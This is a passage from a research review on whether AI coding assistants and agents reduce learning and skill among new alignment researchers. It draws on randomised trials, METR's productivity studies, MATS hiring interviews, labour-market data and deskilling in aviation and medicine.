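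The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading, although Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown. The median person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the median person with AI ran into one. To fix some of these errors, people had to work out how Trio handles unfinished operations, which the quiz then tested. Fixing errors plausibly taught people to debug, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors at random.

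Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its 26 members into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
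| Generation, then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanations | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
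| Repeated AI debugging | Had AI check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. This doesn't show that asking for explanations prevents the loss, because people were assigned the assistant at random but chose for themselves how to use it. Someone who is curious about Trio or already understands the ideas behind it will probably ask more conceptual questions and would also do better on the quiz without AI. If Shen and Tamkin had split the group without AI into its more and less curious members, they might well have found a gap there too.

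*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a study of 54 computer science students, shows how misleading such patterns can be. Students who approved a coding agent's edits one file at a time later answered 78% of questions about their code correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. But the students who approved each file had also scored higher on a web programming test before they started (71% against 60%). The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored lower than users of any other prompting strategy, the opposite of what Shen and Tamkin's patterns would suggest.

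Trials that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same tool give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six such trials. In four of them, learners who were steered away from having AI do the work scored higher on later tests. One of the four was Bastani and colleagues' 2025 experiment in Turkish high-school mathematics classes, where a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answers raised later scores by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains in the other three ranged from 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

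Written advice raised scores by 0.22 standard deviations in one trial. In another, it led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't improve their exam results. So telling newcomers to ask for explanations may help, but a tool that makes them attempt the work first seems more likely to work.

### When AI help improved learning

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial, in which 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about and writing an essay on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool, and about 70% of that half did. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were 3.9 points ahead, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

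Some students broke the rules during the first test, more often in the AI group. Leaving them out shrinks the immediate gain from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27. Nobody broke the rules in the second session. The result is in line with earlier research. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments, many of which used a purpose-built AI tutor, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

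A likely reason for the conflict with the Trio experiment is that the two groups had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their performance. Shen and Tamkin's programmers knew that a quiz was coming, but they were told to hurry, and their pay didn't depend on their scores. The material also differed. Reading a chatbot's explanation is a reasonable way to learn how gene editing works, but people learn debugging largely by doing it, so an assistant that prevents errors also removes practice.

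Contractor and Reyes also held study time roughly constant, and students with AI spent more of it reading and searching and less of it writing. Outside an experiment, people often use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that, since generative AI arrived, students practising mathematics unsupervised have spent less time on the kinds of problems AI can solve and remembered less of the material in supervised tests. This was not a randomised trial, and other things changed over the same years. A research fellow with a deadline is probably more like these students, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers, than like undergraduates with half an hour set aside for learning.

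### Remembering and understanding code

Most of these trials test people within the hour, so any gap in learning might disappear once everyone has forgotten the details. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 undergraduates, who wrote three short C programs using either ChatGPT or a search engine without AI features. The ChatGPT group's programs scored 89%, compared with 69% for the search group's. But the ChatGPT group scored lower on questions about the tasks, with 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. By then, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the search group.

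So the gap lasted at least two days, but it was mainly in memory of one assignment. Forgetting a line of code does little harm if the file is still there. The ChatGPT group also spent only 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the others, and might have remembered as much if they had spent the eight minutes they saved studying their programs.

At least one trial with a delayed test found no clear loss of learning. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes an experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. An AI code generator improved their work during practice but made no significant difference to their test results, either immediately or a week later. A trial this small could easily miss a loss of half a standard deviation, so the result is only weak evidence that there was no loss.

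For alignment researchers, finding faults matters more than remembering code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and developers each write one small program by hand and another with a chat assistant. Once the programs worked, an experimenter planted faults in them and asked the participants to find the faults in their own programs without AI. Participants also looked for faults in a program they had never seen.

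| | Own code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Average time searching for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

On these figures, the assistant saved ten minutes of writing but added half a minute of searching, and participants missed about one more fault in every twelve. That trade-off is worthwhile for a throwaway script but not for code that produces a paper's main result. A researcher who launches an agent and reads only its report is probably closer to the third column, since the participants had at least prompted for the code and fitted it into their program.

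The experiment may also overstate how much knowing their code well helps people find faults. Participants said that remembering how the code used to look had led them to 59% of the faults they found in their handwritten code and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. Memory helps people notice a changed line, but it is much less useful when the agent made the mistake originally, because the faulty line is then the one they remember.

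Balepur and colleagues had half of their students build a variation of tic-tac-toe with a coding agent, based on GPT-4.1, that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would later be asked questions about the code.

The agent group could tell their own code from an equivalent piece 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, while the chatbot group could 96% of the time. The agent group was also worse at saying what a piece of their code was for (63% against 86%), but the two groups were about equally good at predicting what would happen if someone changed it (74% and 75%). This is mildly reassuring, since predicting the effect of a change is closer to what verification requires than recognising one's own code.

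Both groups then had to add features to their game without the agent, and did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out, because the agent group started with better code but understood it less. With AI still available, weak understanding may matter even less. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of ten developers changing unfamiliar code, all three people with middling comprehension who worked without AI failed, while two with AI succeeded. The sample is tiny, but the result illustrates why finished work is a poor test of what someone has learned.

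### METR's trials of speed

Shen and Tamkin's programmers were new to Trio, and learning it took up some of the time that AI might have saved. METR tested 16 experienced open-source developers on code they already knew. Between February and June 2025, the developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with the models of the time. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

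The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. According to Contractor and Reyes, they had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but felt to them as if it had taken about 80.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

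METR considers both figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, often the ones where they expected it to help most. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

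*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and supports METR's suspicion. AI reduced task time by about 6% overall, but by about 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would speed up a lot. So developers can tell to some extent which tasks suit AI, even if they misjudge the size of the benefit, and a trial that is missing those tasks will underestimate how much time AI saves.

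Based on conversations with participants, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much. Neither trial tested the agents of late 2026, so the 19% figure is not good evidence about today's agents, though nobody has a trustworthy replacement for it.

The gap between measured and perceived speed may be the more lasting finding, since it concerns how people judge their own work. People seem to judge their understanding better than their speed. In the trials by Balepur and colleagues and by Oertel and colleagues, people who said they understood their code better also did better when tested on it. This gives some support to the Anthropic employees' belief that they were losing practice, although none of these trials tested whether people can detect a slow decline in their own skill.

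### How far the results apply to alignment researchers

The programming tasks took minutes, while research skill develops over months or years. An early disadvantage could grow, because people who understand less of their first project have less to build on, or it could vanish as they meet the same ideas again. Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered only Trio, so it can't show whether AI use affected general debugging ability. Not knowing Trio would matter little to an alignment researcher whose agents can use it reliably.

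The assistants were also old. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, and Bergh and colleagues used GPT-4.5. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less thought than chat assistants, and Balepur and colleagues' comparison of an agent with a chatbot also suggests this. But if agents make fewer mistakes, people will have fewer to catch. How much the lost learning matters depends on which mistakes remain. In research, many of them are in the design of the experiment, and none of the programming trials tested whether people could catch those.

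No trial described here asked participants to choose a research question, drop a dead end or decide whether to believe a result. Some participants were doctoral students, but they were building small programs. Even for ordinary software engineers, the trials cover a shrinking part of the job. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed engineers twice, six months apart, and 82% reported spending less time writing code, as their work shifted towards directing and checking AI.

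The closest evidence on professional judgment comes from patent law. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. This is one study of a very different job, but if research works the same way, experienced researchers could learn from their agents while newcomers don't, and supervisors who judge by their own experience would underestimate this problem.

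### A trial that would answer the question

A direct test would follow new alignment researchers, such as fellows on a training programme, for at least three months. They would be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first would use agents however they liked. The second would build their first few experiments by hand and then use agents freely. The third would use agents from the start, but before seeing each experiment's results they would have to write down what they expected and explain the code to a mentor. Including the third group would test whether a particular way of using agents protects learning, which Shen and Tamkin's comparison couldn't do.

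Everyone would take the same tests at the start, at the end and six months later. Without AI, they would look for planted faults in finished experiments, such as a classifier whose training and test prompts share templates. They would also propose controls and predict the results of small studies that the organisers had already run. In a separate test, they would have a day to answer a research question using AI agents, and graders who didn't know which group each person was in would check whether the conclusion held up.

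The test with agents matters most. If fellows who had built experiments by hand did better only when working unaided, their extra skill might have little practical value. If they also caught more of the agents' mistakes, a few weeks of slower work at the start would probably be worth it.

Such a trial would be hard to run. It would need about 64 people in each of three groups, or 192 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, so several programmes or cohorts would have to join. Participants would also have to follow the rules. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 25–35% of the participants who weren't allowed AI used it anyway. If 30% of the fellows who were supposed to work by hand used agents throughout, the measured difference could shrink by 30%, and the trial would need about twice as many people. METR's experience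 suggests that others would refuse to join, which is a good reason to keep the period without agents short.

An easier version would have every fellow build two experiments, one by hand and one with agents, randomly assigned, and later test them on both. Each fellow would serve as their own comparison, as in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, so the trial would need far fewer people and nobody would have to give up agents for long. It would not detect any general skill that carried over from one experiment to the other, but a single training programme could run it within a year.

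## Interviews, surveys and job data on junior researchers

Newcomers can build experiments by hand or explain their code to a mentor only if somebody takes them on. Many senior people in alignment expect fewer newcomers to be taken on as agents improve. So far, this expectation is better documented than an actual fall in junior hiring.

### What employers told MATS

MATS, a non-profit that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees' main complaint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so even organisations with money to spend look for people who can already work alone.

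Such people are hard to recognise from an application. Employers therefore relied more on having worked with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague's opinion, than on publications or interviews. Some large organisations instead had trouble getting approval for more staff, even though they had people free to supervise them.

The interviewees thought agents were making it harder for juniors to get hired. They described senior engineers who notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to fix, and juniors who accept the code and keep building on it until someone has to rewrite it. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with research taste, strategic judgment and skill at directing agents.

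MATS sorts researchers into three types, which it first described in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a 2024 report that drew on 31 interviews. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast episode, defines them roughly as follows:

- Connectors define new research agendas and often found organisations to pursue them.
- Iterators develop an agenda through experiments and analysis.
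- Amplifiers help research teams grow, for instance by managing people and projects.

In 2024, MATS found that safety teams at AI companies and small technical organisations most wanted Iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments.

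Employers can hold both views without contradiction, because they have experiments to run now and agents can't yet do the whole job. Newcomers have a harder choice, since someone who spends two years becoming a good Iterator may finish just as demand drops. John Teichman, who did the interviews, told a reader that AI companies already want a mixture of the two types, or at least Iterators with exceptional taste.

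The same reader worried, reasonably, that the jobs for Connectors might never appear. Teichman notes that most organisations started with one Connector, and everyone else iterates on that person's agenda. If agents took over the experiments, a group of ten would not need ten new agendas. For those jobs to exist, Connectors would have to found many more groups, and someone would have to fund them.

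MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't give numbers for most of the claims. The report is good evidence of what a selection of employers believed, which matters because an employer who expects agents to replace juniors may stop hiring them before the agents are ready. It is much weaker evidence that juniors accept more bad code, since nobody gave juniors and seniors the same code to review. Managers may also remember the junior's rewrite and never hear about the senior's mistake. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 report held up, although Teichman's impression is that it was right about the general direction.

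### How apprenticeship tasks disappear

Papailiopoulos no longer needs to ask a student for a quick first test of an idea. He can now get the result from Claude Code "without taking up anyone else's time", as Willison quoted him in February 2026. But the student might have learned something from running the test. Students who join only once an idea has shown promise also see fewer ideas fail.

Software companies give juniors small jobs for similar reasons. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior software engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. The seniors generally reported that with AI they could do the routine coding, first round of debugging and documentation they would once have given to juniors. One startup founder had let many junior engineers go in late 2025, noticed no effect, and couldn't think of anything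 a junior did better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription.

The founder had learned the trade through this kind of chore when he was a part-time developer, writing code to order and debugging every day. He also called the question of who will become the next senior a serious, unsolved problem. An invented example shows how he can be right about both the subscription and the problem.

Suppose a senior researcher spends 100 hours teaching a newcomer in the first year, and the newcomer's pilot studies save the senior researcher 60. Three years later, the newcomer can supervise other people, which is worth 400 hours to whoever employs them. If there is a one in five chance that they still work for the same group, the group can expect 80 of those hours on average. Before agents, the group would get back 140 hours for the 100 it put in. Once an agent does the pilot studies, the group gets back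 only 80 and is better off not taking anyone on, even though the field as a whole would still gain 400 hours for 100.

*Junior engineers tragedy of the commons* makes this argument about software companies, which may keep their senior engineers to oversee agents and leave the training of new engineers to someone else. The argument assumes that the 400 hours of training are worth spending. If agents can do most of the supervising in three years, the training may not be worth the time, and the senior who skipped it will have made the right choice for everyone.

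Many alignment funders care about the whole field rather than one employer, which gives alignment an advantage over the software industry. They can pay for training that no single group would pay for, as they do through fellowships. But a stipend doesn't guarantee a fellow any small projects to learn on, because the mentor can still give the pilot studies to an agent.

One of Yu and Moon's seniors, who worked at a large company, reported that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon's tentative hypothesis is that formal training programmes protected these juniors. They recruited all 14 people through their own contacts, and the eight younger ones hadn't yet started their careers. If they are right about training programmes, small alignment groups without one are probably more like the startup than the large company.

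### What researchers and mathematicians expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought models could already produce plenty of ideas and the hard part was telling good ones from bad. This broadly agrees with what employers told MATS. If they are right, newcomers would need judgment from the start but have fewer experiments from which to learn it.

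One professor in the study by Field and colleagues, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Six people raised the loss of jobs or of human relevance as a risk, and another professor thought companies would need fewer researchers. The study didn't ask specifically about junior roles, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues sought people who had worked on or thought about AI that improves itself, so the participants probably take automation more seriously than most researchers do.

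Early-career mathematicians have already seen AI solve famous problems in their field. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the past couple of months. Almost all of them replied before OpenAI released AI-generated results on 6 October.

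Respondents reported whether the chance had risen or fallen but not by how much, so a drop from 90% to 85% counts the same as a drop from 90% to 10%. The survey also spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating it as rigorous data. The survey shows that discouragement is common, but not how many people will leave.

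The written answers show more clearly what students can lose. One respondent's first paper came about because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could easily do them now, but the work gave the respondent a research project and a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent urges mathematicians to keep giving such projects to students. Another had seen professors refer students to AI when the students had asked for help from a person. A third, whom several professors had asked to check AI-generated proofs, felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker".

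Another respondent asked how hiring committees will recognise ability if an AI can replicate a candidate's papers. Alignment employers may face the same problem with small experiments, which anyone with an agent can now produce. That would give them even more reason to rely on people they have worked with, and make it harder for newcomers without connections to get noticed.

### Payroll and hiring data on young programmers

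Alignment is too small a field to show up in employment statistics. The nearest figures cover young programmers and other workers in jobs that AI can partly do. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews this research. In the best-known study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms after ChatGPT came out. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) gives the figure as 13%, perhaps from an earlier version.

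The 16% fall is relative, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these people lost their jobs. The figure would be the same if young people's employment had stayed level in the exposed occupations and grown by 19% elsewhere.

Evidence from other datasets is mixed on whether AI is to blame. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because hiring slowed rather than because more juniors left. Chandar, using a large US household survey, found no systematic difference in employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI, but this overall comparison could hide a fall among the youngest workers.

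The decline is hard to attribute to AI because it seems to have started too early. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Yu and Moon also point to evidence that entry-level jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain much of this weakening.

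A hiring slowdown also shrinks the youngest group most, even if employers don't prefer older workers. About a quarter of 22- to 25-year-olds turn 26 each year and leave the group. If firms stop hiring, the group shrinks by about a quarter within a year without anyone losing a job, while the number of older workers barely changes. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with others removes the effect of a slowdown across the whole economy, but not of one concentrated in technology companies.

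Researchers from LinkedIn and GitHub compared about 26,000 companies between 2018 and 2024, in a study that one of them, Mar Carpanelli, discussed with Amor in *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. Companies that adopted Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, were 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month than similar companies that didn't, and 6.6% more likely to hire one at entry level. New hires also had more skills outside programming, such as communication and project management, with no fall in coding skills.

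GitHub sells Copilot, and companies that buy it early may differ from others in ways the comparison missed. The result is also compatible with Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's, because a company can hire a junior in more months of the year and still shift its staff towards seniors. Carpanelli is cautious about applying the result to the present, because Copilot mostly completed lines of code in those years. She thinks agents may move demand towards senior engineers and away from the routine work juniors used to train on.

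### How agents could help newcomers

A newcomer with an agent can run a whole project much earlier in their career. The excrement experiment took an afternoon, but its author still had to choose a question, deal with criticism and add a control. In a traditional apprenticeship, a student might have spent months on code for someone else's project before doing any of those things. Some newcomers may therefore develop judgment faster than their mentors did.

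*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* cites a study in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than experienced workers', partly by spreading the best workers' methods. That is encouraging for tasks that already have good methods, such as setting up a training run, but less relevant to a new research question, which may have no established method to copy.

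Agents might also ease the shortage of mentors. Some of the mathematicians no longer had to wait to meet their adviser to clear up a question, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have also taken more of their questions to agents. A mentor with ten hours a week could supervise four fellows who each need two and a half hours, including one hour for technical problems. If agents solved those problems, the mentor could supervise six. The gain would disappear if each fellow then ran twice as many experiments that the mentor had to check, and employers' complaints about uncritical juniors suggest this could happen.

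Help from an agent can also narrow what a student thinks about, which a good mentor might avoid by deliberately holding back ideas. One mathematician gets stuck less often with AI but has missed obvious observations because the AI didn't suggest them, and finds it hard to look for a sixth idea when it has already listed five.

People without engineering training can do more by themselves than they used to, but they still can't easily get into Anthropic's fellowship. Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience, but they need to be strong Python programmers, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

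Agents also cost money. For its Winter 2027 cohort, MATS (2026) offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for compute, 2.5 times their $6,400 stipend. Newcomers outside such a programme may have to pay for agents themselves. Of the 181 mathematicians who described how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly out of their own pocket.

### Fellowship and hiring numbers in alignment

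Alignment programmes are still taking newcomers. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows in its 2024 pilot. It has had more than 200 since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. MATS had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers for its summer 2026 programme, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). 107 of the offers went to people who had listed the empirical track among their interests, so mentors still want people for experimental work.

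MATS (2026) reports that 80% of alumni who finished its fellowship before 2025 now work in AI safety or security, but they looked for their first jobs before agents could run most small experiments. The same figure for the 2025 and 2026 cohorts would be much more informative.

Job advertisements are also inconclusive. Weronika (2026) analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026 and found that 43% called for research skills and 20.7% for software engineering. At AI companies, 39.2% called for software engineering. Employers were evidently still looking for engineers, but the analysis doesn't separate junior from senior posts or show how demand changed over the three years.

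Competition for places at MATS has become much tougher. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* puts the acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The rate was 5.7% in summer 2026. A low rate can result from more people applying, so it doesn't show that anyone wants fewer junior researchers.

MATS also turned away most of the people who offered to be mentors for winter 2026. It accepted 27% of them, down from 100% in summer 2022. There may still be a mentor shortage, since MATS may have rejected people who would have been poor mentors, and supervising a funded fellow for three months is a smaller commitment than employing someone. But the low acceptance rate suggests that good mentors, or salaried posts, are scarcer than people willing to help.

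MATS has also tested whether coding ability predicts how well fellows do. In three successive cohorts before summer 2026, applicants who scored higher on a standard coding test were more likely to get in. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) found almost no relation between those scores and mentors' later ratings of the fellows, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

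Among people who have already passed a demanding selection process, being even better at writing code doesn't seem to make much difference. Newcomers may still need engineering skill, because only people who got in received ratings, and those who got in with a low coding score probably had other strengths that made up for it. A timed test also mostly measures producing code, which agents can now do, and is a weaker measure of whether a fellow understands an experiment.

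MATS (2026) found that mentors' average rating of newcomers stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. But MATS was becoming more selective for much of that time, and mentors may have raised their standards as AI agents improved, so the steady average could hide either a decline or an improvement in newcomers' abilities.

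## Deskilling in aviation, medicine and other professions

Mentors' ratings can't show whether alignment researchers are losing skills, and coding agents are too new for anyone to have tracked the same researchers over many years. Pilots, doctors and programmers handed parts of their work to machines earlier. Some became worse at things they still needed to do, while others gave up a skill with little harm.

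### Airline pilots

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots tested in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in planes with a flight management computer, which works out the route and tracks the plane's progress along it. Only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and its guidance display switched off, and none practised navigating without the computer.

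The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well. During arrival and approach, they followed their assigned course, height and speed about as well by hand as with automation. After an abandoned landing, they did worse with some automation than with none. They strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand with computer guidance and an automatic throttle, but in only 2 of 32 with neither. This looks more like trouble managing the automation than a loss of manual skill.

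The pilots were much weaker at the thinking that goes with manual flying. Without the computer, seven misjudged where to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and only one completed the exercise without a navigation error. They had trouble keeping track of where the plane was and what came next, though they still knew how to use the older radio equipment, which 15 of the 16 tuned correctly.

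Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly switching off the system that warns of such failures. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many didn't investigate. When an altimeter was faulty, five of the 16 pilots never compared it with the others in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots slowed the plane until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

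This experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they moved to automated planes. Casner and colleagues describe an older study that had a baseline. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and awareness of the plane's position had declined significantly.

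Attention may also matter. In the NASA simulator, pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They may have lost the skill because they had stopped following what the computer did, or they may have been less attentive that day. More practice would help with lost skill but not necessarily with inattention.

Regulators have responded mostly with advice. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert from the US aviation regulator, reported a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and during quiet periods on normal flights. EASA, the European regulator, is more cautious about practice with passengers on board. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) recommends it "when feasible", after a careful assessment of the conditions. Neither document is binding, and some European airlines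 still require full automation except during takeoff and landing.

### Endoscopists

The best-known evidence on deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres used the tool only on certain dates, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

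In the three months before the AI tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered detection, and doubts that doctors with an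 average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have paid less attention on days without AI.

The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in that period, lower than their unaided rate in the first. A loss of skill could explain this, but so could a different mix of patients, and the reason for referral is missing from the records for over a third of those examined without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and in a later reply to critics they called their work hypothesis-generating.

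Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after the AI period ended. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

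Pedersen and colleagues suggest that detection may fall only while doctors are still using AI on other patients, and recover once they stop using it. But Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unassisted detection at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI and might have improved more without it. Still, this result makes a large and inevitable loss of skill less likely. The Polish study is a reason to test for deskilling, but it doesn't establish that AI causes it.

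### Surgical trainees

In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so trainees learn by taking a growing part in operations. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control the instruments from a console, and the trainee may do little but watch. Matthew Beane observed robotic and open surgery at five hospitals for two years and interviewed people at 13 more. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), he reports that the approved way of learning worked well in open surgery but not in robotic surgery. Trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane told his university, UC Santa Barbara.

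A small minority learned anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. In a talk transcribed on Amara, Beane says they began to specialise in medical school at the expense of their general education, spent hundreds of extra hours with simulators and recordings, and found ways to struggle through parts of live operations with little supervision. These methods may have worked, but the trainees who used them were probably also unusually determined. Fieldwork like this is a good way to find out how people really learn, but it can't show how many others would succeed by the same route or whether patients came to harm.

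The surgeons no longer needed a trainee's help to complete the operation, though they did not want to stop training people. Similarly, Papailiopoulos no longer needs a student to run a quick first test.

### Assembly language and hand calculation

Early programmers wrote assembly language, in which each line stands for roughly one processor instruction. Compilers now translate more readable languages into these instructions, and most programmers couldn't write a useful assembly program. This seems to have done little harm. No trial tested the effect, but given the software people have written since, it is hard to argue that programmers would have built more by continuing to write assembly.

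Programmers can manage without assembly because they still specify exactly what a program should do, in a language they can read, and can test the result. The compiler follows fixed rules, so its errors can usually be reproduced and fixed once for everybody. When it fails, programmers can go back to an earlier version and wait for one of the few specialists who still understand assembly to fix it. People who study malicious software still have to learn assembly because they rarely have the original source code.

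Similarly, someone who has forgotten long multiplication can still tell that 48 × 52 isn't 24,960, because 50 × 50 is 2,500. They only need to know roughly how large the answer should be.

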